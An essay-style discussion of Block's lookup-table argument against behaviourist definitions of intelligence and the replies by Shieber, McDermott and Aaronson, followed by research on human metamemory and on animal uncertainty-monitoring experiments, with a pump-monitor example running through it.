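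A learned rule can also respond to inputs that no example covered. Suppose the plant's records had included no pump that was hot, shaking and recently serviced. Build A would have had an empty row for that combination. B would have given an answer, but not necessarily a good one. Its answer could depend on accidents of training, because weights of −3 and 0 for maintenance fit the other seven combinations equally well. With a weight of −3, the sum for the new case is 1 and B stays silent, but with a weight of 0, the sum is 4 and B sounds the alarm. Build C would have given the new case its usual probability of 0.17, because it could have estimated the effect of maintenance from pumps with at most one warning sign, and it combines what it has learned about each reading by assuming that the readings are independent.

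Block does not think a system is intelligent just because it can answer new inputs. Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist could turn "You don't agree with me" into a question by exchanging the pronouns, and it could do the same with sentences Weizenbaum had never seen. Block still thought it had no intelligence. Its rules were general but had nothing to do with what the sentences were about, whereas B's weights at least reflect how often pumps fail.

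That probably doesn't make B's processing rich enough. B applies one principle, that warning signs add up and recent maintenance counts against them, and it can't use that principle for another purpose or revise it after a false alarm. If richness requires abstract principles of learning and problem solving, B has almost none. A mainstream functionalist can reasonably deny that B has a mind for that reason, without claiming that it is really a lookup table. The same reason would not automatically exclude a system with thousands of learned rules, some of which selected or corrected others. Block's example shows at most that a system can be too simple to have a mind, whatever answers it gives, and he doesn't specify how much organisation would be enough.

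## What the size of a lookup table shows

Block's machine has to remain a thought experiment because a table of all possible conversations would be too large for any machine that people could build. A real system that converses well must therefore work in some other way, but it is much harder to show from this that the system thinks.

### Counting the conversations

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the table argument to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine with a large enough dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of it. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) adds that they wanted a definition to include how a machine arrives at its responses. Their view is close to Block's psychologism, which came twenty-five years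 later, although McCarthy went on to attribute beliefs to thermostats.

The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test has room for 100. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version of the machine stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the branches, but that still makes (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ of them. McDermott lets the judge type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones. He arrives at about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn and about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes for fifty exchanges. (His figures actually multiply out to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the tree is impossible to build either way.)

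A large neural network with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. On Block's figures, there are 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences, or more than sixty for every bit in the network. The network could not store even a yes or a no for each opening, so it cannot be storing all conversations. At Shieber's figure of about five bits a word for English, a conversation of 100 twenty-word sentences takes about 10,000 bits, so the network could store about 1.6 billion of them. But a judge who can type anything would almost never follow one of those conversations to the end.

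The pump monitor's table grows in the same way. With three yes-or-no inputs, build A needs eight rows. With 300 inputs, it would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while build B would need only 300 weights and a threshold.

### Sensible replies without the explosion

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, thought that the task of intelligence was to avert an exponential explosion of search. Search explodes in this way when each further step multiplies the work. If each step multiplies it by ten, three more steps take a thousand times as much work. This idea suggests repairing the behaviourist definition by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts the explosion. Block credits this proposal to Dennett, who told Block that he accepted it.

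Block replies that anyone who adopts the new definition has conceded psychologism, because the definition classifies two systems with the same behaviour differently based on what happens inside them. For the same reason, an input-output functionalist like Pelczar cannot adopt it.

Block also finds "avert" ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, the definition may exclude people, because human thought may rely on methods that would become unmanageable if our tasks were longer. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify, because clever engineering might postpone it until a reasonable test was over.

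Shieber gives a more exact version. He points out that the table's storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, though its search time does not, and that people dislike the machine's reliance on memorising. He therefore requires a system to converse sensibly without this exponential growth in storage. Equivalently, the system must handle conversations at least as long as the logarithm of its storage. Block had called the repair ad hoc, but Shieber can fairly say that his condition excludes only memorising.

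The condition is easy to apply to the monitor that waits for two warnings in a row. The tree that engineers built for it holds 14 responses and runs out after three readings, which is close to log₂ 14, or about 3.8. A tree for 24 readings would hold over 33 million responses. The two-state version has a four-entry table and can run for years. It therefore easily meets the compactness condition, although hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Shieber's definition excludes it only because it cannot hold a conversation.

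### A few trees and a bag of tricks

Block notes that his original machine performs perfectly, whereas people misread sentences, get bored, reply by free association and complain about how long the test is taking. His most realistic machine is a hybrid that does only as well as most people. It might combine a relatively small number of trees with "a bag of tricks" like those in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. The designers could also restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. Block accepts that such devices only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thinks they might postpone it beyond the point that human conversation requires.

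This is the closest of Block's examples to a system of learned heuristics, although programmers would write its tricks by hand. If it worked, it would be compact, and Block assumes it would still be unintelligent.

McDermott objects that nobody has produced the tricks that would shrink the table. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate subtree for every name the judge might give. A programmer would instead save the name in a memory location and use one subtree for all names. This is a standard technique, but McDermott argues that no short list of such techniques would do much to shrink a tree of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. Shrinking it substantially would require work on syntax, meaning and how conversations move between topics, which McDermott counts as research in artificial intelligence.

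The saved name also changes how the machine works. Like state S2 in the two-state monitor, it records something about the past and later helps produce an output. So each such trick replaces stored answers with internal states that have causal roles, which are what a mainstream functionalist looks for. Block called the original machine unintelligent because it applied a very simple process to an enormous memory. That reason gets weaker as the memory shrinks and the process becomes more complicated, and he gives no other reason to call the hybrid unintelligent.

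McDermott was writing about hand-written programs that anyone could expose in minutes. Language models do much better, and nobody writes their rules, so meeting his demand to see the tricks now means finding out what a network learns in training.

### A machine that simulates particles

To show that economy isn't enough for intelligence, Block imagines a computer that simulates you particle by particle. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body, works out how the light from a screen affects them, and moves a robot's fingers as yours would move. He assumes Newtonian physics for simplicity. The computation would be vast, but it would not grow exponentially, because simulating a second hour means solving the same equations again. The machine therefore meets the amended definition. Block thinks it is arguably unintelligent, because it only computes particle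 trajectories, even when it simulates you doing philosophy.

This example is weaker than the table. A simulation that detailed would contain a counterpart of each of your neurons, and the counterparts would depend on one another as your neurons do. A mainstream functionalist has good reason to say that the simulation thinks, even if the computer's instructions refer only to particles. Block admits that he has no room to argue the case properly. Shieber reports that Block later thought he had gone too far in making a similar claim about a machine that simulates a person's psychology.

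### How long a memorising machine could last

Shieber wants to show that an ordinary conversation can rule out memorising without anyone looking inside the machine. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose someone claims that two complicated diagrams of dots and lines differ in structure. You secretly pick one, redraw it with the dots rearranged, and ask that person which one it was. If the diagrams have the same structure, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times running is about one in a million. So after twenty correct answers you can be almost certain that the claim is true, though you have no deductive proof of it.

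The Turing Test can work similarly:

1. Say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks.
2. The judge tries *k* sequences chosen at random. A system without the capacity has a chance of less than e to the power −*k*/16 of responding sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. That is about 1 in 500 when *k* is 100, and about 1 in 10²⁷ when *k* is 1,000.
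3. A system that relied on memory would need stored replies for half of all possible sequences, and their number grows exponentially with length.
4. The universe can hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The logarithm of that number is about 670, so a memorising machine as big as the universe could cope with about 670 bits of conversation, or less than a minute of talk.
5. A system that keeps passing tests of a minute or more is therefore almost certainly not relying on memory alone.

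Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds that a machine has to fetch its replies. A bigger store holds more conversations, but signals take longer to cross it. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so to find the longest possible test in seconds, we take the base-2 logarithm of the storage and divide the result by 16.7.

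| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, at the greatest density he considers | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, but a signal must reach the edge of the store and return during the test | 26.9 seconds |
| As above, with the stricter physical limit that depends on surface area | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

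Extra space adds little time. Making the universe ten times as wide would multiply its volume by a thousand but raise the first figure by only 0.6 seconds. By the same formula, a memorising machine with the storage of the 10¹²-parameter network would last about 2.6 seconds, or nine words.

Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that creatures the size of electrons could record his tapes and the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. He concedes that the table machine is logically possible, which is all Block needs to refute a definition. But Shieber's calculation is enough if we only want to know whether an actual system is a lookup table.

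The assumption of random sampling is harder to satisfy in practice than the assumption about physics. Real judges do not choose at random from everything anyone could type, and a system with good rules for common questions would do best with judges who asked them. Shieber recognises the related danger that a demonstration on topics the programmers have prepared can produce the same transcript as a genuine test. He therefore thinks the test convinces only the judge who chose the questions.

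Shieber also describes a six-line program that passes two Turing Tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. The program has no conversational ability of its own, which a judge could discover by testing it alone but not from its size. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, not to have proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

### Does a compact program need concepts?

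In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the lookup table to argue that anyone who thinks computers cannot pass the Turing Test must show that passing would take too many resources. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of everything the second person would say in each possible exchange is finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. A skeptic could argue that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so no program can be much more efficient than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and no prospect of proving it soon even if it is true.

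Aaronson then considers a reply to Searle that infers cognition from compactness. On this view, a giant table would understand nothing, but a small, efficient program that conversed equally well would understand, because we could explain its size only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. He finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The reply seems to imply that of two programs with identical behaviour, one has a mind *because* it is small.

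A mainstream functionalist can avoid that implication by treating smallness as evidence of internal organisation and saying that the organisation is what matters. The inference is then only as strong as the claim that only concepts and reasoning could make a program both small and successful. The claim is plausible for a long conversation on any subject, but neither Aaronson nor Shieber proves it, and Block, in proposing his hybrid, guesses that it is false.

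### Compiling a mind into a table

McDermott disputes the assumption that the table would be mindless. He agrees that if actors had filled it in by imagining every conversation, it would merely transmit their thoughts after a delay. So he looks for a way to produce the table without actors.

McDermott imagines that psychologists one day write a program that models a person accurately, leaving conscious experience aside. If it runs for only an hour, the program can reach only finitely many states, and it never returns to an earlier one because it keeps a record of what the judge has typed. A diagram of these states, with an arrow for each possible input, is therefore a tree equivalent to the one in Block's machine. An automatic procedure could convert the program into such a machine, much as programmers speed up software by storing results in advance. McDermott concludes that we should attribute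 to the converted program whatever mental states we attribute to the original. He thinks people resist this because they look at the trivial program that consults the table and forget the table.

We can convert the pump monitor's build C into build A by running C on all eight combinations and writing down its outputs. In the seventh case, C had a probability of 0.82, whereas A has only the word "alarm". McDermott could answer that the conversion left out two inputs, how often bearings fail and what false alarms cost. If each of these can take a hundred values, the table needs 8 × 100 × 100 = 80,000 rows to match C in every case. But each row still contains only an alarm or a silence. The table has no state that, like C's probability, rises when bearings fail more often but stays the same when false alarms become more expensive.

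The conversion therefore preserves C's behaviour but removes the separate states that made C the better candidate for having a belief. If engineers instead replaced each of C's multiplications with a small table of products, C would still have a state for the probability. It loses that state only when one table covers the whole calculation. An input-output functionalist will still accept McDermott's conclusion, but a mainstream functionalist can accept that his ideal program thinks and deny that the table does.

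### What a compact rule can do without

A system that answers well but is far too small to store its answers must generalise beyond stored cases. Every day, Build B with 300 inputs would receive combinations that no plant had recorded. If its alarms remained accurate, its weights would have to reflect some regularity in how pumps fail.

Generalising does not require beliefs or reasoning, however. A pocket calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers gives the right answer for 10²⁰ pairs, though its circuit is far too small to store them. On most views, it has no beliefs about any of them. Aaronson suggests that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we may be asking whether she has an internal algorithm that answers a large set of questions in a reasonable time. In that sense, the calculator might know how to multiply, and B might know how to detect a failing pump.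 But a belief also has to combine with various desires and support further conclusions, and an algorithm can answer one kind of question quickly without doing either of these things.

Size does not favour build C over build B either. With 300 inputs, B needs 301 numbers. C needs two likelihood ratios for each input, plus the prior odds of failure and the relative cost of a false alarm, for a total of 602. C is twice as large, although it was the better candidate for having a belief.

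## Human self-monitoring and learned cues

People also rely on rough cues, including when they judge their own memory. If you can't recall an actor's name, you may still feel sure that you know it. That feeling may come from detecting the stored name or from cues that usually mean a name is there, and most of the evidence favours cues. This matters for the pump monitor because hardly anyone would deny that judging one's own memory is cognition.

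### Two levels

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe metacognition as a relation between two levels of processing. The object level does ordinary cognitive work, such as learning a word or searching memory for a name. The meta level contains a model of the object level, and this model is updated as the work proceeds. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop an object-level process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

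The relation between the meta level and the object level has to be asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two heads of department who tell each other about their departments are therefore not at different levels. Control also needs monitoring, because giving orders provides no information about how the work is going.

For example, a student may study each item on a list until she judges that she knows it well enough, and then move on. Her judgement is monitoring and her decision to move on is control. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49 per cent of the items. Monitoring can therefore guide what people do even when it is badly wrong. So Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an instrument whose distortions should be measured, as an optical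 scientist might treat a telescope.

The pump monitor has no meta level, because a pump is not a cognitive process. But suppose engineers add a supervisor for build B, whose sensors sometimes fail to send a reading. In the plant's records, B was usually right when all three readings arrived and often wrong when one was missing. The supervisor learns from these records to pass on B's verdict when it counts three readings, and otherwise to make B take the readings again. It monitors and controls B. It is less clear whether it has a model of B, since it has only a count of the readings received.

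### Detecting a memory or counting clues

The psychologist J. T. Hart, who began the experimental study of the feeling of knowing in 1965, thought people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to a program that checks a computer's directory for a file's name without opening the file. The monitor would save people from searching for things they had never learned and explain why the feeling of knowing is usually accurate.

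Koriat proposed instead that people can tell whether they know something only after they start searching memory for it. The search brings fragments and associations to mind, and the feeling of knowing is stronger the more of them there are and the more easily they come. On this *accessibility* account, people cannot directly check whether the fragments are correct, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling too. That would not be expected if the feeling came from a monitor that detected the stored item.

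Koriat tested this on thirty students with forty strings of four consonants. Students saw each string for one second and then named the ink colours of words for about 18 seconds. They then reported as many of the string's letters as they could and rated their chance of picking it out from eight options. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, which discouraged guessing.

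Koriat compared trials that had the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the students gave higher ratings when they had reported more wrong letters. Yet in 15 of 19 comparisons, they were worse at recognising the string. Some of these averages come from very few trials. Students reported four wrong letters on only two trials, and both times the letters were exactly those of the previous string. The average rating for those trials was 90 out of 100.

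The students' ratings nevertheless predicted recognition well overall. As the number of reported letters rose from none to four, the average rating rose from 18 to 88, and correct recognition rose from 12 to 90 per cent. The number of letters reported, whether right or wrong, was a good predictor because 89 per cent of them were correct. Koriat concludes that people judge their memory accurately mainly because what they remember is mostly right.

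The supervisor's count works for the same reason. If most readings are correct, B will do better with three readings than with two. But a vibration sensor that has jammed at 1 still sends a reading, and the supervisor counts it like any other.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) repeated the test with general knowledge. Thirty-six students read 95 questions, wrote down any answers they knew, and rated their chances of choosing the right answer from four options. Koriat then sorted the questions by the answers students gave. Fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, but none named Augustus. Only six answered the question about Bob Dylan's original surname, and all six were right.

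On 52 questions, most of the answers were right, and students who felt surer of a question were much more likely to choose correctly. On another 37, most of the answers were wrong, and the ratings did not predict success. When students gave these deceptive questions their higher ratings, they estimated their chance of choosing correctly at 94 per cent on average, but they were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The pattern was similar when Koriat looked only at questions that a student had left blank, so students were not just defending answers they had already written.

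In a second experiment, thirty students had five seconds to rate their chances of choosing the right answer from two options. Koriat used the 37 deceptive questions, 37 others that had produced about as many answers but mostly right ones, and 36 that had produced few answers of any kind. The ratings below leave out the few cases in which a student thought of an answer within the five seconds.

| What the question usually brought to mind | Average rating | Correct choices |
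|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| Wrong answers | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| Few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% |

The students were as confident about the deceptive questions as about those that brought right answers to mind. They were almost 18 points more confident about the deceptive questions than about those that produced few answers, but no more accurate. Within the deceptive set, 24 of the 30 students did worse on the questions they felt surer about.

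The last comparison in the table needs some caution because Koriat compared different questions rather than adding a misleading clue to the same question. He also notes that some of the wrong options for the third set were unusually tempting, which lowered its score. The match between the first two ratings is stronger evidence, since an internal monitor that detected the right answers should have produced different ratings for those sets.

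A defender of such a monitor could point out that in the first experiment, students gave an average rating of 95 per cent after a right answer and 84 after a wrong one. Koriat suggests that right answers come to mind more easily and that the students responded to that ease. His earlier work supports this, but he did not measure ease in this experiment. The results therefore show that people rely heavily on cues, but do not entirely rule out another source of information.

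### Familiarity and fluency

People also judge what they know by how familiar the question seems. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, reports several studies in which seeing words from a question beforehand strengthened people's feeling of knowing the answer but did not help them remember it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first and that the amount of accessible information matters later, but only if the question is familiar enough. One heuristic would then determine whether another is used, which is more organisation than B has.

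Another cue is fluency, or how easily the mind processes something. Koriat (2015), in *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes an experiment in which the size of the type affected people's predictions of which words they would remember, but did not affect which words they remembered. In another, people answered questions and then predicted whether they would recall their answers later. The faster they had answered, the more confident they were of recalling the answer, but they were less likely to recall the quick answers.

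Fluency can even outweigh the content of what people remember. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some participants to recall six occasions when they had been assertive and others to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because it had been hard to think of so many.

People have beliefs about memory and can reason from them. You might conclude that you ought to know an answer because you once took a course on the subject. Koriat distinguishes such *information-based* judgements from *experience-based* ones, which rest on a feeling. But people do not always use their beliefs about memory. In one study, students who had just learned pairs of words predicted that they would recall about as many after a year as they would immediately. They took the delay into account only when asked how many they would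 forget.

### Is monitoring by cues a separate kind of metacognition?

Philosophers disagree about what these findings imply about metacognition. In *How does metacognition work?*, Joëlle Proust argues that a person can evaluate her own thinking without examining the content of her thoughts. She calls this the "vehicle theory" because the cues come from the neural activity that carries a thought rather than from the thought's content. These cues include how soon the activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it is. The brain learns how these cues have correlated with success and failure, and adjusts its thresholds to match. This produces a feeling that guides action, such as continuing to search for a name. A person can have this feeling without the concept of knowledge or the thought "I know this".

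The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. As Proust describes his view, we are aware of our own sensations and emotions, but we infer our beliefs and intentions from these and from background knowledge, with the same ability that we use to understand other people. On this view, we have no dedicated mechanism for monitoring our own cognition. When someone says that a name is on the tip of her tongue, she is interpreting ordinary effects of a memory search, such as fragments of the name and an urge to keep looking, as a sign that she knows it. Creatures that cannot interpret themselves would have only first-order mental states, which concern the world and what they want from it, not their own minds.

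A reader of Proust's post suggested that her view is close to Carruthers's, since both deny direct access to the contents of the mind and involve some kind of inference. Proust replied that the inferences Carruthers describes lead to a conclusion about what one believes, whereas the cues she describes only predict whether a task will succeed. She also thinks monkeys and rodents can make such predictions although they cannot attribute mental states to themselves.

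The philosopher Nathaniel Greely argues that neither the philosophical arguments nor the experiments give us reason to think feelings of knowing belong to a distinct, primitive mechanism with its own inputs. But he allows that these feelings may still be a form of metacognition that does not require concepts, which he considers a significant claim in itself.

Koriat's work gives Greely some support. Koriat argues that there is no separate monitoring module with access to information beyond what the memory search has retrieved, and that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to remember. Proust could accept this and still say that the brain uses the by-products in a special way, but the memory experiments can be explained without that claim. They also leave open whether Carruthers is right about self-interpretation, because every participant already had the concept of knowledge and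 had to express the feeling as a percentage. Subjects without that concept, such as animals that are allowed to decline a difficult trial, provide a better test.

It is also hard to say where monitoring one's own cognition begins. The novelist Scott Bakker asked Proust whether seeing darkness is metacognitive, since it makes people slow down or switch on a light when they cannot see well. Proust answered that darkness may simply be a cue that someone has learned to respond to. She thinks metacognition's specific function is to evaluate and improve information. A pupil that shrinks in bright light also regulates vision, but she thinks its function is to protect the eye.

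By this standard, B is not metacognitive, since it evaluates a pump. The supervisor comes closer to meeting the standard, because its count indicates how reliable B's verdict is and it uses the count to get better readings. Yet engineers could replace both devices with one rule that treated a missing reading as another cue and had "read again" as another output. The combined rule would behave the same way without two levels. An input-output functionalist therefore cannot say the supervised monitor has metacognition and the combined rule lacks it. Nelson and Narens's scheme concerns how information flows inside a system, so it suits a mainstream functionalist better.

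### The argument from human heuristics

The students in Koriat's experiments responded to the number of letters or clues that came to mind, and presumably few of them could have explained why that number was informative. If their self-monitoring was cognitive and depended on learned heuristics, then depending on learned heuristics does not disqualify a system such as B from being cognitive, even if it responds to cues without any grasp of why they work.

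The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the cues are learned. The experiments show that people use cues, but not that they acquired them from experience. Proust's claim that the brain adjusts its thresholds to past results would fill this gap. Koriat also reports that when people study the same list repeatedly, their predictions depend more and more on how long each item took to learn, and they are less confident about items that took longer. That is some evidence of learning, but people might be born with a tendency to trust what comes easily and only refine it later. However, the objection to B was that it followed cues blindly, which would apply equally to an innate heuristic.

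A more serious problem is that a process can contribute to cognition in a person without being enough for cognition on its own. A nerve cell may help you believe something, but we would not say the cell believes it. The feeling of knowing likewise occurs in someone who already has beliefs and goals, which affect how she uses it.

In Koriat's example, people who want to learn as many items as possible restudy the ones they feel they know least well, while people who want to learn only a few choose ones they feel they know better. The same feeling leads to opposite choices, depending on the goal. B lacked this flexibility in the changed-cost test. The supervisor lacks it too, because it always requests new readings at a count of two, even if the pump will burn out before they arrive.

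Koriat also calls people "blind followers of their metacognitive judgments", but their goals matter too. In an experiment he ran with Morris Goldsmith, students answered every question and rated their confidence, then decided which answers to volunteer when wrong ones carried a penalty. For recalled answers, the rank correlation between confidence and volunteering was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The students volunteered the answers they were surest of, but the correlation doesn't measure how many they volunteered. A student who volunteered the three answers she was surest of and one who volunteered her surest thirty could both score 1. How sure students had to be before they volunteered an answer depended on how much they stood to gain from being accurate.

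People can also overrule the feeling. Koriat notes that someone who knows an irrelevant factor has affected her feeling may try to correct for it or judge on some other basis. The supervisor has only its three readings to judge by, and an engineer who discovers that a jammed sensor is producing one of them cannot simply tell it to take that into account.

Koriat thinks that consciousness makes this flexibility possible, because the heuristics operate unconsciously but produce a conscious feeling that people can weigh against their goals and beliefs. If he is right, the supervisor lacks this too. But a functionalist can ask whether a signal that nobody felt could play the same role, as C's probability does on a very small scale when it is combined with how bad a false alarm would be. Proust also thinks that feelings help to settle conflicts between possible actions, although she says she is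 still trying to work out why some of them are conscious.

The appeal to beliefs and goals shows that a mind needs more than one cue-based process, but not that it needs anything other than heuristics. The beliefs and goals that direct a student's feeling of knowing might also depend on heuristics, many of them learned. If so, she would differ from the supervisor in how many heuristics she had and how they were connected. The memory experiments did not test this possibility, because they examined how people judge what they know, not how they form beliefs.

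Any functionalist can accept that using heuristics does not disqualify a system from having cognition, because a heuristic that contributes to cognition in a brain could play the same role in a machine. Concluding that the supervisor itself has metacognition requires a stronger assumption, something like input-output functionalism about a single process. On that view, anything whose confidence depends on cues as a person's does is monitoring itself as a person does. Pelczar's theory does not make this assumption, because it attributes minds by similarity to a whole brain.

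The reply about beliefs and goals fits mainstream functionalism, since it makes the status of a cue depend on its relations to other internal states. An input-output functionalist could use part of the reply by counting rewards and instructions as inputs, but would still have to attribute the same self-monitoring to a lookup table that matched people's choices. A mainstream functionalist could deny that the table self-monitors, since it has no separate states for confidence and for goals, but could not deny this merely because a system's states worked by learned heuristics, if the system did have those separate states.

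## Animal experiments on uncertainty

Animals can't rate their confidence as a percentage, so researchers let them decline to answer instead. In an *opt-out task*, an animal is given easy and hard trials. A right answer earns food, and a wrong one usually leads to a short timeout. The animal can also skip a trial, often for a smaller but certain reward. An animal that could tell when it was likely to be wrong should skip the hard trials and attempt the easy ones. Several species do this, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether these animals are monitoring their own minds or have only learned which situations turn out badly.

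### Declining a hard trial

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes how J. David Smith's group first tried the task in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. On half the trials Natua heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and had to respond "High". On the others he heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and had to respond "Low". A third response let him skip the trial and get an easy one instead. Natua skipped most often at about 2,085 Hz, less than one per cent below the high tone, which was close to the smallest difference he could hear. He also swam slowly and wavered on some trials. Observers who did not know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch as his skipping did.

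In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) analyse about 3,000 trials by a rhesus macaque called Murph. He saw boxes of lit pixels at 60 densities and had to call the lower 30 "sparse" and the upper 30 "dense". He could also skip a trial. Skipping brought no reward and only moved him to the next trial, but he still did it, most often near the boundary between sparse and dense. People often show the same pattern and say they skip because they feel unsure.

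In these tasks, the animal can see or hear the difficult stimulus when it decides. *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) tested memory instead. A macaque saw a picture, waited, and then on two-thirds of trials chose between taking a memory test and declining it for a less preferred food. On the other third, it had to take the test. After long delays, the macaques did worse on the tests they had to take but stayed accurate on the tests they chose. Hampton also ran trials with the usual wait but no picture. The macaques declined the test far more often on these trials, so they were not just responding to how long they had waited.

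Other species have done less well. Hampton notes that birds failed when they had to choose before seeing the test, and Sutton and Shettleworth concluded in 2008 that pigeons showed no such monitoring of memory. Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys two versions of the sparse-dense task. In one, a third response, "middle," earned a reward for intermediate densities, and the capuchins used it. In the other, the third response skipped the trial, and the capuchins hardly used it in the first experiment.

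Some of these results may not be final. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, cite a later experiment in which capuchins accurately expressed confidence and doubt, but still consider the evidence on capuchins unclear. They report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their cognitive processes. In 2007, Foote and Crystal found that rats declined difficult tests most often and did worst on difficult tests that they could not decline. Crystal (2019) accepts that later models without metacognition made this result less promising. However, Templer, Lee and Preston (2017) strengthened the evidence for rats by reporting that they carried the decline response over to new tests of memory for odours.

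### A model that learns only from rewards

Le Pelley (2012) argues in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning explains the monkeys' behaviour. On this account, an animal learns how well each response has worked in each situation and chooses the one that has worked best. Answering hard stimuli often leads to timeouts, so the animal can learn to decline them without knowing that it is uncertain.

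A small model of this kind shows how much the account can explain. Suppose boxes come in five equally common densities. Densities 1 and 2 are sparse, 4 and 5 are dense, and the correct answer for density 3 is "sparse" half the time and "dense" half the time. The animal's vision is imprecise, so a box of density 2, 3 or 4 looks like its true density on 60 per cent of trials and like each neighbouring density on 20 per cent. Densities 1 and 5 have only one neighbour, so they look like their true density on 80 per cent of trials. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −1, and declining to answer is worth 0.3.

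For each way a box can look, the animal stores a value for each response. After a trial, it updates the value of the response it made:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value).

If an answer's value starts at 0, a success raises it to 0.1 and a failure then lowers it to −0.01. As long as the animal sometimes tries every response, each one's value settles near its average outcome.

| How the box looks | Chance that the better answer is right | Value of that answer | Value of declining | Response |
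|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 | "sparse" |
| 2 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.3 | "sparse" |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 0.3 | **decline** |
| 4 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.3 | "dense" |
| 5 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 | "dense" |

The model declines 60 per cent of boxes at density 3, 20 per cent at densities 2 and 4, and none at the extremes, so its rate of declining peaks in the middle, as Murph's did. It would be right on 86 per cent of trials if it had to answer every time, but it is right on 95 per cent of those it answers when it can decline. Accuracy also improves among boxes of the same density. At density 2, it rises from 90 to 100 per cent because the model declines when the box happens to look like density 3. The model also reproduces Foote and Crystal's two findings, since it declines most at density 3, where it would be right only half the time if it had to answer.

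Smith and colleagues object that a dolphin at the limit of its hearing has no third kind of tone to learn about, because it cannot tell whether the tone is high or low. They doubt that any listener could pick out a separate category 15 Hz below the high tone. This is a good objection to the idea that Natua learned a label for "middle" tones. But the small model has no such label. It requires only that unclear impressions recur and that answers to them are wrong more often than answers to clear ones.

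In their 2015 article, Smith and colleagues fitted an associative model to Murph's choices. One number sets how quickly errors weaken a response, and another sets how attractive skipping is. The model's predictions differed from Murph's proportions by 0.019 on average. They then fitted a "metacognitive" model, in which Murph sets two confidence boundaries and skips any stimulus that seems to fall between them. With boundaries at levels 27.1 and 34.2, the average difference was 0.014. When they used the second model to imitate the first, the average difference was only 0.0013.

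They conclude that the models are two descriptions of the same curve and don't reveal the psychology behind it. The small model's choices don't reveal how it works either, since it would make the same choices if it stored two boundaries on either side of 3 and no values. An input-output functionalist would see no further question to settle once the two agreed on every possible input. But Murph's curve covers only one set of rewards and penalties, and two systems that agree on that set may respond differently when the rewards change.

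### How well the controls work

One control is to delay the feedback. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, Smith, Redford and colleagues gave participants their results only after a block of trials, so that they could not connect a timeout with a particular stimulus. People and one of two monkeys still used the uncertainty response appropriately. Couchman and colleagues found in 2010 that macaques could learn to avoid the hardest trials without feedback after each trial. In his article, Le Pelley responds to that result and maintains that reinforcement learning can explain it too.

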